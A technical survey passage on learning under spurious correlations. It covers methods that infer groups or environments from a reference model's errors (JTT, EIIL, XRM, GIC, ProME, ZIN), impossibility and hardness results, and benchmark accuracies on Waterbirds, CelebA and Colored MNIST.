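$$R_e = \mu_e^2 + \sigma_e^2,$$

where $\mu_e$ is the average prediction error, counting over- and underestimates with opposite signs, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the errors. A shift in the variables changes the first part, and noise contributes to the second. The method minimises

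$$\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2 + \gamma\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\mu_e^2),$$

where $w_e$ is the environment's share of the data and $\alpha$ is now a fraction of environments. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives an older method, anchor regression, which penalises the ordinary average of $\mu_e^2$.

In a linear model where each environment displaces the variables by a fixed amount, the objective equals the highest expected squared error over an explicit set of displacements. For anchor regression, this set is an ellipsoid whose shape depends on the average squared displacement in training. For CVaR anchor regression with a small enough $\alpha$, the set contains every weighted average of the training displacements and their negatives, scaled by $\sqrt\gamma$.

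In Londschien's example, 90 per cent of the data have displacements of 1 or −1 along one axis, and 10 per cent have displacements of 3 or −3 along another. Anchor regression needs $\gamma = 10$ to cover the rare shifts, but it then also covers displacements of 3 along the first axis. With $\alpha = 0.1$, CVaR anchor regression covers the rare shifts at $\gamma = 1$. The set it covers is a diamond with corners at the four training displacements, so it gives up less accuracy on the common environments.

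The guarantee assumes that noise at deployment follows its average distribution in training, so it does not bound the risk in an unusually noisy environment. Noise also inflates the estimate of $\mu_e^2$ from $n_e$ examples by $\sigma_e^2/n_e$ on average, which makes small or noisy environments look shifted.

The protected set contains displacements of limited size, whereas IRM's contains arbitrary changes in spurious relations. In the two-input version of Colored MNIST, the inputs and the label average zero in every environment, so the average error of any linear predictor without a constant term is also zero. The penalty then disappears, and the method reduces to ERM and cannot detect that the link between colour and label is unstable.

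### Environments made from a single dataset

A developer with no record of environments might try to create them by splitting a dataset. A random split is useless because both halves follow the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting by an arbitrary variable produces different environments but may destroy the invariance that matters.

Colored MNIST shows that a poor choice of environments can make IRM favour the spurious feature. Suppose someone pools the training images and splits them by whether the label matches the digit or was flipped. Shape then predicts the label perfectly in one part and is always wrong in the other, while colour matches the label 85 per cent of the time in both. By IRM's criterion, colour is the core feature and shape the spurious one. Splitting by whether the label matches the colour has the opposite effect, because colour is then unstable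 and shape is right 75 per cent of the time in both parts. Methods that infer environments from a model's mistakes therefore depend on the first model making those mistakes because it relies on the spurious feature.

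## Inferring groups from a model's mistakes

A neural network usually learns the easiest useful feature first. In Waterbirds that feature is the background, so a briefly trained network correctly classifies most landbirds on land and waterbirds on water but misclassifies many birds on the other background. The developer can therefore use its errors as a rough list of the minority examples, without needing group labels. This first network is called the *reference model*, and its errors are used to train a second network for deployment.

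The list of the model's mistakes helps only if the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature and causes more of the errors than wrong labels do.

### Just Train Twice

In Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues published in 2021, the developer trains a network by ERM for a limited number of passes through the data and collects the set $E$ of training examples that it misclassifies. The developer then trains a new network in which each example in $E$ counts $\lambda$ times:

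$$J(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

The first run has to stop early, because a network that fits every training example makes no errors and leaves $E$ empty. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first run lasted 40 to 60 passes and lower with fewer or more, so the developer needs the group-labelled validation set to choose the number of passes.

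The table gives the worst-group test accuracy on four datasets. Its last three columns describe the group on which ERM did worst:

| | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | Group's share of training data | Group's share of $E$ | Fraction of group in $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
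| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

On average, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points and closed 75 per cent of the gap between ERM and group DRO. Its average accuracy was 4.2 points below that of the best method on each dataset. Worst-group accuracy rose least on MultiNLI, where the worst group was only about twice as common in $E$ as in the training data.

Even on Waterbirds, four fifths of $E$ lies outside the worst group. Liu and colleagues found that waterbirds on water were 2.4 times as common in $E$ as in the training data and made up more than half of the set, although their background matches their label. They suggest that class imbalance is the cause, since only 23 per cent of the training images show waterbirds. When they removed these examples from $E$, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.7 per cent. When they instead replaced every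 example in $E$ with a random one from the same group, accuracy was still 86 per cent. The second network's worst-group accuracy thus depends on the mix of groups in $E$, and hardly at all on which members of each group are included. Part of JTT's benefit comes from balancing the classes, and on CivilComments balancing the labels alone did about as well as group DRO.

### A fixed list and a moving tail

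JTT's objective $J$, divided by the total weight, is the average loss under a single reweighted distribution, and it contains no maximum. On Waterbirds, $E$ holds about 5 per cent of the images, and $\lambda = 50$ would raise the weight of waterbirds on land from 1.2 to 14 per cent. This gives a weak bound on the group's loss. Because losses are never negative, the average loss of the group's members in $E$ is at most the average loss over $E$ divided by the group's share of $E$. For waterbirds on land, this bound is more than five times the average loss over $E$.

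CVaR gives a valid bound when the assumed share is small enough, but it did much worse in these experiments, with worst-group accuracy of 75.9 per cent on Waterbirds and 64.4 per cent on CelebA. In the noisy version of the numerical example, a reference model with the listed losses misclassifies the minority examples, and its predictions differ from the wrong labels, so $E$ contains both the minority and the mislabelled examples. All errors get equal extra weight, so two thirds of the extra weight goes to the minority, compared with half of the weight under CVaR at level 0.1.

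CVaR and JTT differ more as training proceeds. Suppose the second model brings the minority's loss below 0.1. CVaR then gives the minority no weight until its loss rises again, while the mislabelled examples stay in the tail. JTT with $\lambda = 10$ keeps 43 per cent of the weight on the minority whatever its current loss. Liu and colleagues observed this kind of instability in CVaR on Waterbirds. The worst group made up between 1 and 10 per cent of the CVaR tail during training, and at times the tail contained only a fifth of that group.

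They also tested a version of JTT that recomputes the list $E$ from the second network's errors at regular intervals. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6 per cent with an update every 50 passes, 86.8 with one every 30, 72.1 with one every 20 and 77.1 with one every 10. They left open why a fixed list works better. One plausible reason is that the later errors of a partly corrected model no longer point to the spurious feature.

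An earlier method, Learning from Failure, trains both models at the same time. To make the first model rely on easy features, it replaces the usual loss with $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability of the recorded label and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. This multiplies each example's usual gradient by $p^q$. With $q = 0.5$, an example with $p = 0.81$ keeps 90 per cent of its gradient and one with $p = 0.04$ keeps 20 per cent, so the model gets better at what it already does well. The second model weights each example by

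$$\frac{\ell_1}{\ell_1 + \ell_2},$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the two models' ordinary losses on it. An example that only the first model finds hard has a weight near 1. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the method's worst-group accuracy was 78.0 per cent on Waterbirds, 77.2 on CelebA, 70.2 on MultiNLI and 58.8 on CivilComments, below JTT on all four.

### The split that most violates invariance

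The same errors can define environments for an invariance method. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start from a fixed reference model $\tilde\Phi$ and look for the split of the data on which it is least invariant. Their method, EIIL, gives each example a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$ and solves

$$\max_q \sum_e \Big|\tfrac{d}{dw}\tilde R_e(w\tilde\Phi, q)\big|_{w=1}\Big|, \qquad \tilde R_e = \frac1n\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell_i.$$

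The quantity inside the bars is the gradient from the IRMv1 penalty. The developer then fixes the environments and trains a new model on them with IRM or group DRO. EIIL searches for the worst-case partition only once, using the reference model. Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between updating the partition and training the final model, but found no benefit.

For a binary classifier with the logistic loss, the best split has a simple form. Let $m_i$ be the reference model's score for the recorded label. Example $i$ contributes

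$$\frac{d}{dw}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-w m_i}\big)\Big|_{w=1} = \frac{-m_i}{1+e^{m_i}},$$

which is negative if the model's answer is right and positive if it is wrong. Contributions with opposite signs cancel within an environment, so the sum is largest when one environment holds all the errors and the other all the correct answers. This is JTT's split again, but JTT gives the errors a fixed extra weight instead of treating the two parts as environments.

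On Colored MNIST, ERM relies on colour, so it misclassifies roughly the images whose colour does not match the label. Separating these images from the rest creates a sharper contrast between environments than the original split does. With IRM as the second stage, Creager and colleagues reached 68.4 per cent test accuracy, compared with 65.5 for IRM on the original environments and 13.8 for ERM. On Waterbirds, with group DRO as the second stage, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3 to 78.7 per cent, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3 to 96.9. Group DRO with the true groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6 per cent. Reference models that had not finished training gave better environments on this dataset.

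"Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" (EIIL) also introduced a version of the UCI Adult income data in which race and sex predict income in the training set, but the correlation reverses in the test set. EIIL reached 78.8 per cent accuracy on the test set, against 61.3 for adversarially reweighted learning and 31.1 for ERM.

In another experiment, Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST while colour still matched the label in 85 per cent of the training images. With more than 20 per cent of labels flipped, colour predicts the label better than shape does, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. Between 10 and 20 per cent, EIIL did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10 per cent, ERM learned shape by itself and did well, while EIIL failed. The reference model's errors were then mostly images with flipped labels, and splitting the data by those errors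 leads IRM to treat colour as the core feature. With a reference model that used colour alone, EIIL did well at every noise level.

### Clusters in the model's features

A reference model's internal features can separate groups that its answers do not. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) argue in *No Subclass Left Behind* that the features should do so in the cases that matter, when the model is much less accurate on one subclass of a class than on another. If the two subclasses had the same distribution of features, the model would be equally accurate on both.

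GEORGE trains a network by ERM, reduces the dimension of its last-layer features and clusters them separately within each class. It chooses the number of clusters automatically, then splits clusters further to find small ones that standard algorithms tend to miss. Finally, it runs group DRO with the clusters as groups, minimizing the worst-case loss over all mixtures of clusters. If each subclass has its own normal distribution in a known feature space, the excess worst-group loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the same rate as with true subclass labels.

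GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3 to 76.2 per cent on Waterbirds. The gain on CelebA was smaller, from 40.3 to 53.7 per cent, because only 14 per cent of the cluster that best matched blond men were blond men. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered features from a separate network, pretrained on a large image collection, the best cluster was 93 per cent blond men and worst-group accuracy reached 87.3 per cent, close to the 89.3 per cent that group DRO reached with true group labels. On the other datasets, the pretrained features did worse than the reference model's own, so the developer still has to choose between them.

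Clusters can also reveal a problem without any retraining. On Waterbirds, the ERM model's accuracy was 97.3 per cent overall but 76.8 per cent in the worst cluster. The true worst-group accuracy was lower still, at 63.3 per cent.

### Mistakes on held-out data

Training errors are unreliable evidence about groups because a network gradually memorises the examples it first got wrong. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) avoid this by training two networks, each on a random half of the data. Every training example is new to one network, so that network's prediction reflects how it generalises.

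Holding out data is not enough, because ERM gets many minority examples right even when it has not seen them. XRM therefore pushes both networks towards the spurious feature. At each step, it looks at the prediction for an example from the network that does not train on it. If that network gives its favoured class a probability $p$, XRM replaces the example's label with that class with probability

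$$\Big(p - \frac1k\Big)\frac{k}{k-1},$$

where $k$ is the number of classes. With two classes this is $2p-1$, so a prediction with $p = 0.9$ replaces the label 80 per cent of the time and an even guess never does. The replacement changes something only when the prediction was a mistake. On Waterbirds, nearly all the changed labels belonged to the two mismatched groups, so the labels came to describe the background instead of the bird. The developer picks the settings that change the most labels.

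After training, XRM puts an example in one environment if either network misclassifies it and in the other if both classify it correctly. Each combination of environment and class is then a group for group DRO. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, was 80.4 per cent with XRM's groups and 80.5 per cent with human group labels, compared with 63.9 per cent for ERM.

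The inferred groups were less reliable with other training methods. When Pezeshki and colleagues discarded data until all groups were the same size, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 44.6 per cent with XRM's groups and 71.1 per cent with human labels. On MultiNLI, however, XRM's groups did better, at 72.0 per cent against 52.4 per cent with human labels.

XRM can still confuse minority-group examples with mislabeled ones. Pezeshki and colleagues mention another method, CrossSplit, which treats a confident mistake on held-out data as a sign that the label is wrong.

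### Comparing two datasets

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, look for evidence beyond one model's errors. Their method, GIC, uses a second dataset in which the groups have different proportions. A core feature should predict the label equally well in both datasets, and a spurious feature should not. GIC trains a classifier whose output $\hat a$ is a guess at the spurious attribute, by minimising

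$$H(y, \hat a) - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat a)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{comparison}}(y \mid \hat a)\big).$$

The cross-entropy $H$ is low when the guess agrees with the label in training. The second term rewards a guess whose relation to the label changes between the datasets.

Suppose a background matches the label 95 per cent of the time in training and half the time in the comparison data. The divergence is then 0.49, compared with zero for a stable core feature. If the background matches 90 per cent of the time in the comparison data, the divergence is only 0.017, and GIC behaves like ERM unless $\gamma$ is large. The comparison data can be a validation set or, with a modified objective, unlabelled images from the place of deployment. A developer with neither can resample the training set according to a reference model's errors, but this again assumes that a model's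 mistakes reveal the groups.

Han and Zou compared inferred groups by passing them to the same second-stage methods. With group DRO on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 75.6 per cent for groups from ERM's predictions, 77.2 for EIIL's and 80.2 for GIC's. The differences on CelebA were larger with Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different groups. The accuracies were 80.6, 84.9 and 89.4 per cent, in the same order. For these results, Han and Zou used group labels on validation data to decide when to stop training.

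GIC's grouping errors on CelebA followed a pattern, as it often classed women with short hair as men. Han and Zou note that this harms methods that resample groups, because the supposed group of blond men then contains many blond women. It may help Mixup, because blending in a short-haired face does more to break the link between blond hair and the features typical of women.

### Three recent changes

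Methods from 2025 and 2026 alter different parts of this procedure. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, change how much each error counts. They keep the features of an ERM network and train its last layer to output an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes, from which they compute an uncertainty

$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_k (e_k + 1)}.$$

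They then retrain the last layer on half of the validation set without using group labels, sampling each class equally often. Correctly classified examples have a weight of 1, and misclassified examples have a weight of $u$.

Worst-group accuracy was 92.2 per cent on Waterbirds, 84.4 on CelebA, 74.5 on MultiNLI and 80.2 on CivilComments. Ye and colleagues describe the weights as emphasising uncertain errors, but $u$ cannot exceed 1, so under their formula an error never counts more than a correct answer, and a confident error counts least. That may protect the model from wrong labels, but it also gives less weight to minority examples that the first model confidently misclassified. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from the equal classes and the fresh data. On Waterbirds, the validation set has a higher proportion of mismatched images than the training set.

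In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) create environments by transforming the data, for example by recolouring or rotating digits, rather than by splitting it. They learn a probability distribution over the transformations together with the model. Unlike an adversary, this distribution adjusts to lower the training objective. A penalty on its KL divergence from a starting distribution keeps it from settling on a few easy transformations. For losses between 0 and 1, switching to another distribution within KL divergence $\rho$ of the learned one raises the expected loss by at most $\sqrt{\rho/2}$, or 0.1 for $\rho = 0.02$.

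With the IRM penalty, this method scored 72.3 per cent on Colored MNIST, compared with 66.8 for IRM on the usual environments and 72.2 for IRM on a better pair chosen by hand. On Waterbirds, the group DRO version reached 87.8 per cent worst-group accuracy with a ResNet50. In an ablation with a smaller network, worst-group accuracy was 78.0 per cent with or without the learned distribution. Matymov and colleagues acknowledge that someone must still specify the family of transformations, and a developer who can list recolouring already suspects that colour is spurious.

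ProME (Wang et al., 2026) infers environments from the network being trained instead of from a separate reference model. After a short period of ERM, it averages the features of each class into a prototype. Each example's margin is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other class's prototype. ProME splits the data at the median margin into two environments and continues training with the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties. It then freezes several saved versions of the network, fits a new last layer to each on group-labelled validation data, and keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy.

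Wang and colleagues prove that a true group's error rate is at most the higher of the two environments' error rates plus the total variation distance between the group and the nearer environment. A median split makes this distance large for small groups. The lower half of the Waterbirds training set contains about 2,400 images, of which at most 56 are waterbirds on land, so the distance is at least 0.97 and the bound is too loose to be useful.

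ProME's worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0 per cent over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, against 83.9 for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. The figures for earlier methods come from their own publications and not from matched runs. In matched runs on Waterbirds, the new last layer mattered far more than the environments:

| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | Before the new last layer | After |
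|---|---|---|
| ProME's environments | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Split by loss instead of margin | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| Environments from a separate, frozen model | 69.0% | 90.6% |
| No invariance penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |

Fitting the last layer on group-labelled training data instead of validation data lowered ProME's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.5 to 73.8 per cent.

### When the core feature is easier to learn

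Pezeshki and colleagues tested the shared premise directly with four versions of Colored MNIST. Colour is easier to learn than shape in all four, but it is the core feature in only two. In the test, the spurious feature matches the label 10 per cent of the time:

| Core feature | Shape matches label in training | Colour matches label in training | ERM | XRM with group DRO | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
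| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |

When colour is the core feature, ERM does as well as possible, and XRM removes much of what ERM learned. In the second row, shape is the stronger predictor. EIIL failed in this kind of setting, but XRM still succeeds. Its label changes favour whatever the networks learn first, so XRM depends more on how easily a feature is learned than on how strongly it predicts the label.

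The first and last rows have the same pooled training data, as do the middle two, so a developer could not tell from that data whether to use XRM or ERM.

### Two spurious features

A reference model's errors may reveal only one of several spurious features. Suppose the background matches the label for 95 per cent of images and the lighting for 90 per cent, independently within each class, and the two classes are equally common. The best classifier that uses both features follows the background when the two disagree, so its errors are exactly the 5 per cent of images with a misleading background. Another 9.5 per cent have a helpful background and misleading lighting, and the classifier labels all of them correctly. If JTT counts each error 19 times, the background matches the label for only half of the reweighted data and is no longer useful. The lighting still matches for 90 per cent, so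 the second network can rely on the lighting instead.

Ye and colleagues tested methods on the CheXpert X-rays, with groups defined by race, sex and diagnosis. Worst-group accuracy was 22.0 per cent for ERM, 60.4 for JTT and 73.6 for Evidential Alignment. Average accuracy fell from 90.8 per cent with ERM to 75.2 with JTT and 79.9 with Evidential Alignment. JTT and Evidential Alignment clearly helped the worst group, but the figures do not show whether they reduced reliance on both race and sex. Evidential Alignment balances the diagnoses, and JTT may do so indirectly, which could account for part of the gain.

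Clustering can find a second feature that errors alone would miss. In a skin-cancer dataset that Sohoni and colleagues studied, 48 per cent of the benign images contain a coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. GEORGE separated the images without a patch, and in 70 per cent of runs it also split these by whether the lesion had needed a biopsy for diagnosis. The ERM model's area under the ROC curve was 0.957 overall, 0.922 without patches and 0.875 for the biopsied lesions. Training on the clusters barely changed the last two figures, to 0.912 and 0.876. Group DRO with the true subclass labels reached 0.923 and 0.875, so more accurate groups would not have helped either.

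## What cannot be learned without outside information

Methods that infer groups from a model's mistakes succeed on some versions of Colored MNIST and fail on others, even when the pooled training data is the same. Refining these methods cannot fully solve the problem, because inputs and labels alone do not determine which features are core.

### Two worlds with the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with two features, shape and colour, each of which points to one of two equally common labels. Shape matches the label in 75 per cent of the examples and colour in 85 per cent, and within each class their errors are independent. At least two worlds could have produced these data:

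- In the shape world, the label copies the shape 75 per cent of the time. Colour then follows the label, matching it 80 per cent of the time in one environment and 90 per cent in another.
- In the colour world, the label copies the colour 85 per cent of the time. Shape then follows the label, matching it 80 per cent of the time in one environment and 70 per cent in another.

With the two environments pooled in equal parts, both worlds give exactly the same distribution of shapes, colours and labels.

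Now take the group that matters for robustness, in which the core feature is right and the spurious feature is wrong. In either world, this group contains the same two inputs in equal numbers:

| Shape points to | Colour points to | Label in the shape world | Label in the colour world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose a classifier answers 1 with probability $q_1$ on the first input and $q_2$ on the second. Its accuracies on the group are

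$$A_{\text{shape}} = \tfrac12 q_1 + \tfrac12(1-q_2), \qquad A_{\text{colour}} = \tfrac12(1-q_1) + \tfrac12 q_2,$$

and they sum to one. At least one of them is therefore one half or less. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives this short proof and describes the underlying idea as folklore.

The example generalizes. Lin and colleagues prove that for any such data-generating process, there is another process with different core features and the same distribution. This second process draws the spurious feature first, then the label conditional on that feature, and finally the original core feature conditional on both.

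Lin and colleagues also trained networks on images from both worlds. In the test images, the spurious feature matched the label only 10 per cent of the time:

| Test accuracy (%) | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with recorded environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Core feature alone | 72.1 | 85.0 |

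Only IRM did well in both worlds. It used the environment labels, which identify the feature, colour or shape, whose relation to the label changes.

### What each method assumes

The argument shows that no method using only pooled inputs and labels can guarantee worst-group accuracy above one half in every possible world. More data, a larger network or a better loss cannot help, because the two worlds produce the same pooled data. Guessing at random whenever the features disagree achieves one half in both worlds, so one half is the best possible guarantee.

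A method can still succeed in the world it happens to be used in. One that always relies on shape gets every example in the group right in the shape world and every one wrong in the colour world. Its success depends on an assumption, and the methods covered so far make different ones:

| Methods | Added assumption | Feature treated as core in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tail losses and divergence balls | Every group has at least a minimum share | Neither in particular |
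| Limited adversaries | Groups have simple descriptions | Neither in particular |
| EIIL, JTT and similar methods | Networks learn spurious features first | Shape |
| IRM with recorded environments | Only spurious relations vary between environments | Whichever has the stable relation |

Assuming a minimum group share makes the CVaR bound valid, but not necessarily low. Examples in which only shape is right make up 11.25 per cent of the data, and those in which only colour is right make up 21.25 per cent. At an assumed share of 0.1, CVaR covers both groups, so no classifier can bring the worst-case error rate below one half. Simplicity is also not enough to choose between the groups, because "colour contradicts the label" is as short a description as "shape contradicts the label".

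The learned-first assumption does distinguish between the features, and it is sometimes justified. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in a model where the spurious feature is frequent and stronger than the core feature, training fits the spurious feature faster at the start. But a developer cannot check whether a real dataset meets those conditions without already knowing which feature is spurious.

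### Environments from time or place

Lin and colleagues propose using an auxiliary variable $z$, such as the time or place at which someone recorded each example. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho(z)$ that divides the examples among $K$ environments, and solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\; R(w\circ\Phi) + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(w\circ\Phi) - R_k(w_k\circ\Phi)\big].$$

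Here $R$ is the average loss and $R_k$ is environment $k$'s contribution to it. The sum measures how much the loss would fall if each environment had its own classifier $w_k$ on top of the features $\Phi$. The adversary chooses the split that maximizes this sum, but it can only use splits that depend on $z$.

Two conditions decide whether ZIN finds the core features:

- **Core relations stay stable.** Once the core features are known, no split based on $z$ gives further information about the label.
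- **Spurious relations vary.** For every spurious feature, some split based on $z$ changes its relation to the label.

Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient when the method selects from a list of features, given a suitable $\lambda$, a flexible enough classifier and some technical assumptions. The conditions are also necessary. If a core relation varies with $z$, ZIN can discard a core feature. If a spurious relation never varies, ZIN keeps the feature because it improves prediction without incurring a penalty. The theory extends to linear mixtures of features but not to general neural networks.

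In the shape world, suppose that the 80 per cent environment comes from the first half of the year and the 90 per cent environment from the second. The lowest possible cross-entropy loss is 0.562 using shape alone and 0.354 using both features. Splitting by date lowers the loss by 0.0085 when both features are used, but does not lower it when shape is used alone. ZIN therefore selects shape alone only if $\lambda$ is above about 24. In the colour world, the same procedure would identify shape as unstable and could select colour instead.

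One experiment tested the conditions directly. Lin and colleagues simulated examples spread over a map, with a core feature that was right 80 per cent of the time. The spurious feature matched the label 99.9 per cent of the time in one half of the map and 80 per cent in the other, so only one of the two map coordinates was informative. They measured the lowest accuracy over four test environments, in which the match rate ranged from 99.9 down to 10 per cent:

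| Variable used to infer environments | Core relations stable? | Spurious relation varies? | Lowest test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | Yes | Yes | 77.3% |
| Informative coordinate | Yes | Yes | 77.2% |
| Other coordinate | Yes | No | 16.8% |
| The inputs themselves | No | Yes | 26.0% |
| Inputs and label | No | Yes | 58.9% |

ERM scored 16.6 per cent. The last row shows why the training data cannot serve as their own auxiliary variable. An adversary with access to the label can put each label in a separate environment, where a constant answer is always right, so even the core feature is penalised.

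Choosing $z$ requires some knowledge of how the data arose. In a test of land-cover classification from satellite data, with Africa held out, ZIN scored 66.1 per cent with location as $z$ and 62.5 with climate, against 58.3 for ERM. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score with climate to climate itself helping to predict land cover, which breaks the requirement that core relations stay stable.

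*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduces TIVA, a follow-up method that searches for the auxiliary variable among the inputs. It looks for features that are statistically independent of the label, and it assumes "faithfulness", meaning that causal influences never cancel out exactly. Under this assumption, a feature independent of the label cannot be one of its effects, and it gives no further information about the label once the label's direct causes are known. It can still reveal environments if it affects how a spurious feature relates to the label. TIVA is consistent with the impossibility result because it assumes faithfulness and needs a suitable extra feature. The example with shape and colour has no such feature, because both shape and colour predict the label.

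### Two criteria for inferred groups

The groups a reference model produces can mislead an invariance method even when the model relies only on spurious features. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) derives two necessary criteria for the groups, assuming core and spurious features are independent given the label.

Their *falsity exposure* criterion requires any spurious information that predicts the label to predict it differently in at least two groups. Splitting by a model's errors can violate this. In the earlier example with background and lighting as spurious features, the errors separate the images by background alone. Lighting predicts the label equally well in both groups, so IRM does not penalize a model for using it.

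The *label balance* criterion requires the labels to have the same proportions in every group. Suppose that shape is right 75 per cent of the time for each label. In a group where half the labels are positive, an image with a positive shape has a positive label 75 per cent of the time. In a group where 80 per cent are positive, the figure is

$$\frac{0.8\times0.75}{0.8\times0.75+0.2\times0.25} = 92\%.$$

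Shape now fails the invariance test even though it is the core feature. The problem arose in practice when Chen and colleagues applied EIIL to MNLI. One inferred group had 2.87 examples of one label for each example of the other, and the second group had 0.17.

Chen and colleagues' own method, SCILL, divides the data according to a reference model's predictions until those predictions are nearly independent of the label within each group. It then reweights the examples to balance the labels. On a version of MNIST with two spurious features, a colour and a patch, SCILL with the IRM penalty reached 67.5 per cent test accuracy, compared with 51.0 for EIIL and 50.6 for ERM. A classifier using only the digit's shape could reach about 75 per cent. When they chose the settings using data from the test distribution, EIIL's accuracy rose to 63.6 per cent and SCILL's stayed at 67.5. SCILL's guarantee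 still requires a reference model that uses the spurious features as well as possible and ignores the core ones.

### Identifiable but hard to find

Recorded environments and unlimited data may be enough to determine the core features without giving a practical way to find them. One approach is to test every subset of the features, but 100 features have about $5\times10^{20}$ subsets of size 20 alone.

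*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of features has the same non-zero regression coefficients in two environments. This holds even when the variances and covariances in both environments are known exactly and the environments differ enough to identify the core features. No fast method can therefore solve the problem in general unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. Ordinary regression on the same data is easy, so the difficulty lies in finding a stable set of predictors.

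NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, but Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that randomly generated instances can be hard too. In their construction, the label depends on a hidden combination of a few features among many, and a spurious feature has a different relation to the label in each environment. The hidden combination alone maximises a score that rewards prediction and penalises variation between environments. An exhaustive search can find it from polynomially many examples, but takes exponential time.

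To claim that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the combination, Zhou and colleagues assume that there is a family of prediction problems from which anyone can generate examples, but in which no such algorithm can recover the few features that matter. They motivate this assumption with the planted clique problem, the task of finding a hidden set of mutually connected points in a random network, which researchers widely believe to be hard. They do not derive the assumption from that problem, and they note that some similar problems are easy because each relevant feature visibly correlates with the label.

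In the construction behind Gu and colleagues' theorem, the spurious feature is easy to detect because its covariance with the label changes between environments. The hard part is finding the features that predict the label at all. The theorem is therefore better evidence that finding predictive features is hard than that separating stable from unstable ones is.

In simulations, which by default used 20 features and four core ones, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. Many practical problems should be easier. If the spurious features' correlations with the label clearly vary between environments and those of the core features do not, a developer can screen the features one at a time. More varied environments also reduce the data needed. In one of Zhou and colleagues' models, halving the differences between environments quadruples the number of examples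 the learner needs, and no number is enough if the environments are identical.

### Edits that keep the label

A developer can also supply outside information by editing examples in ways that should not change their labels, such as putting a new background behind a bird. A developer who keeps the label after this edit is asserting that the background is not a core feature. In the example with two features, keeping the label after recolouring rules out the possibility that colour is the core feature.

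Real images often have several spurious features, and the available edits may cover only some of them. Alavi studies this case in a model where a core feature and several spurious features are independent given the label. Training on edited data makes the covered features random. Logistic regression then gives each remaining feature a vote equal to its log-odds, $s = \ln\frac{u}{1-u}$, where $u$ is the fraction of training examples in which the feature matches the label. A group of examples with an intact core feature is classified correctly if

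$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{uncovered, helpful}} s_j \;-\; \sum_{\text{uncovered, misleading}} s_j \;>\; 0.$$

Suppose that the core feature matches the label 80 per cent of the time, the background 95 per cent and the lighting 90 per cent. Their votes are 1.39, 2.94 and 2.20. The table gives the total for each group, with negative totals meaning that the model gets the whole group wrong:

| Misleading features | No edits | Background edited | Both edited |
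|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.53 | 3.58 | 1.39 |
| Background | 0.64 | 3.58 | 1.39 |
| Lighting | 2.13 | −0.81 | 1.39 |
| Both | −3.76 | −0.81 | 1.39 |

Editing the background lowers accuracy on the group with misleading lighting, because a helpful background had been outvoting the lighting. The worst group is always one in which every uncovered spurious feature is misleading. That group's total is the core feature's vote minus the votes of all the uncovered features. Covering another feature raises this total, so worst-group accuracy never falls. This holds only if the evaluation includes every combination of features. On a benchmark without the bottom row, editing the background would lower worst-group accuracy from 100 per cent to zero.

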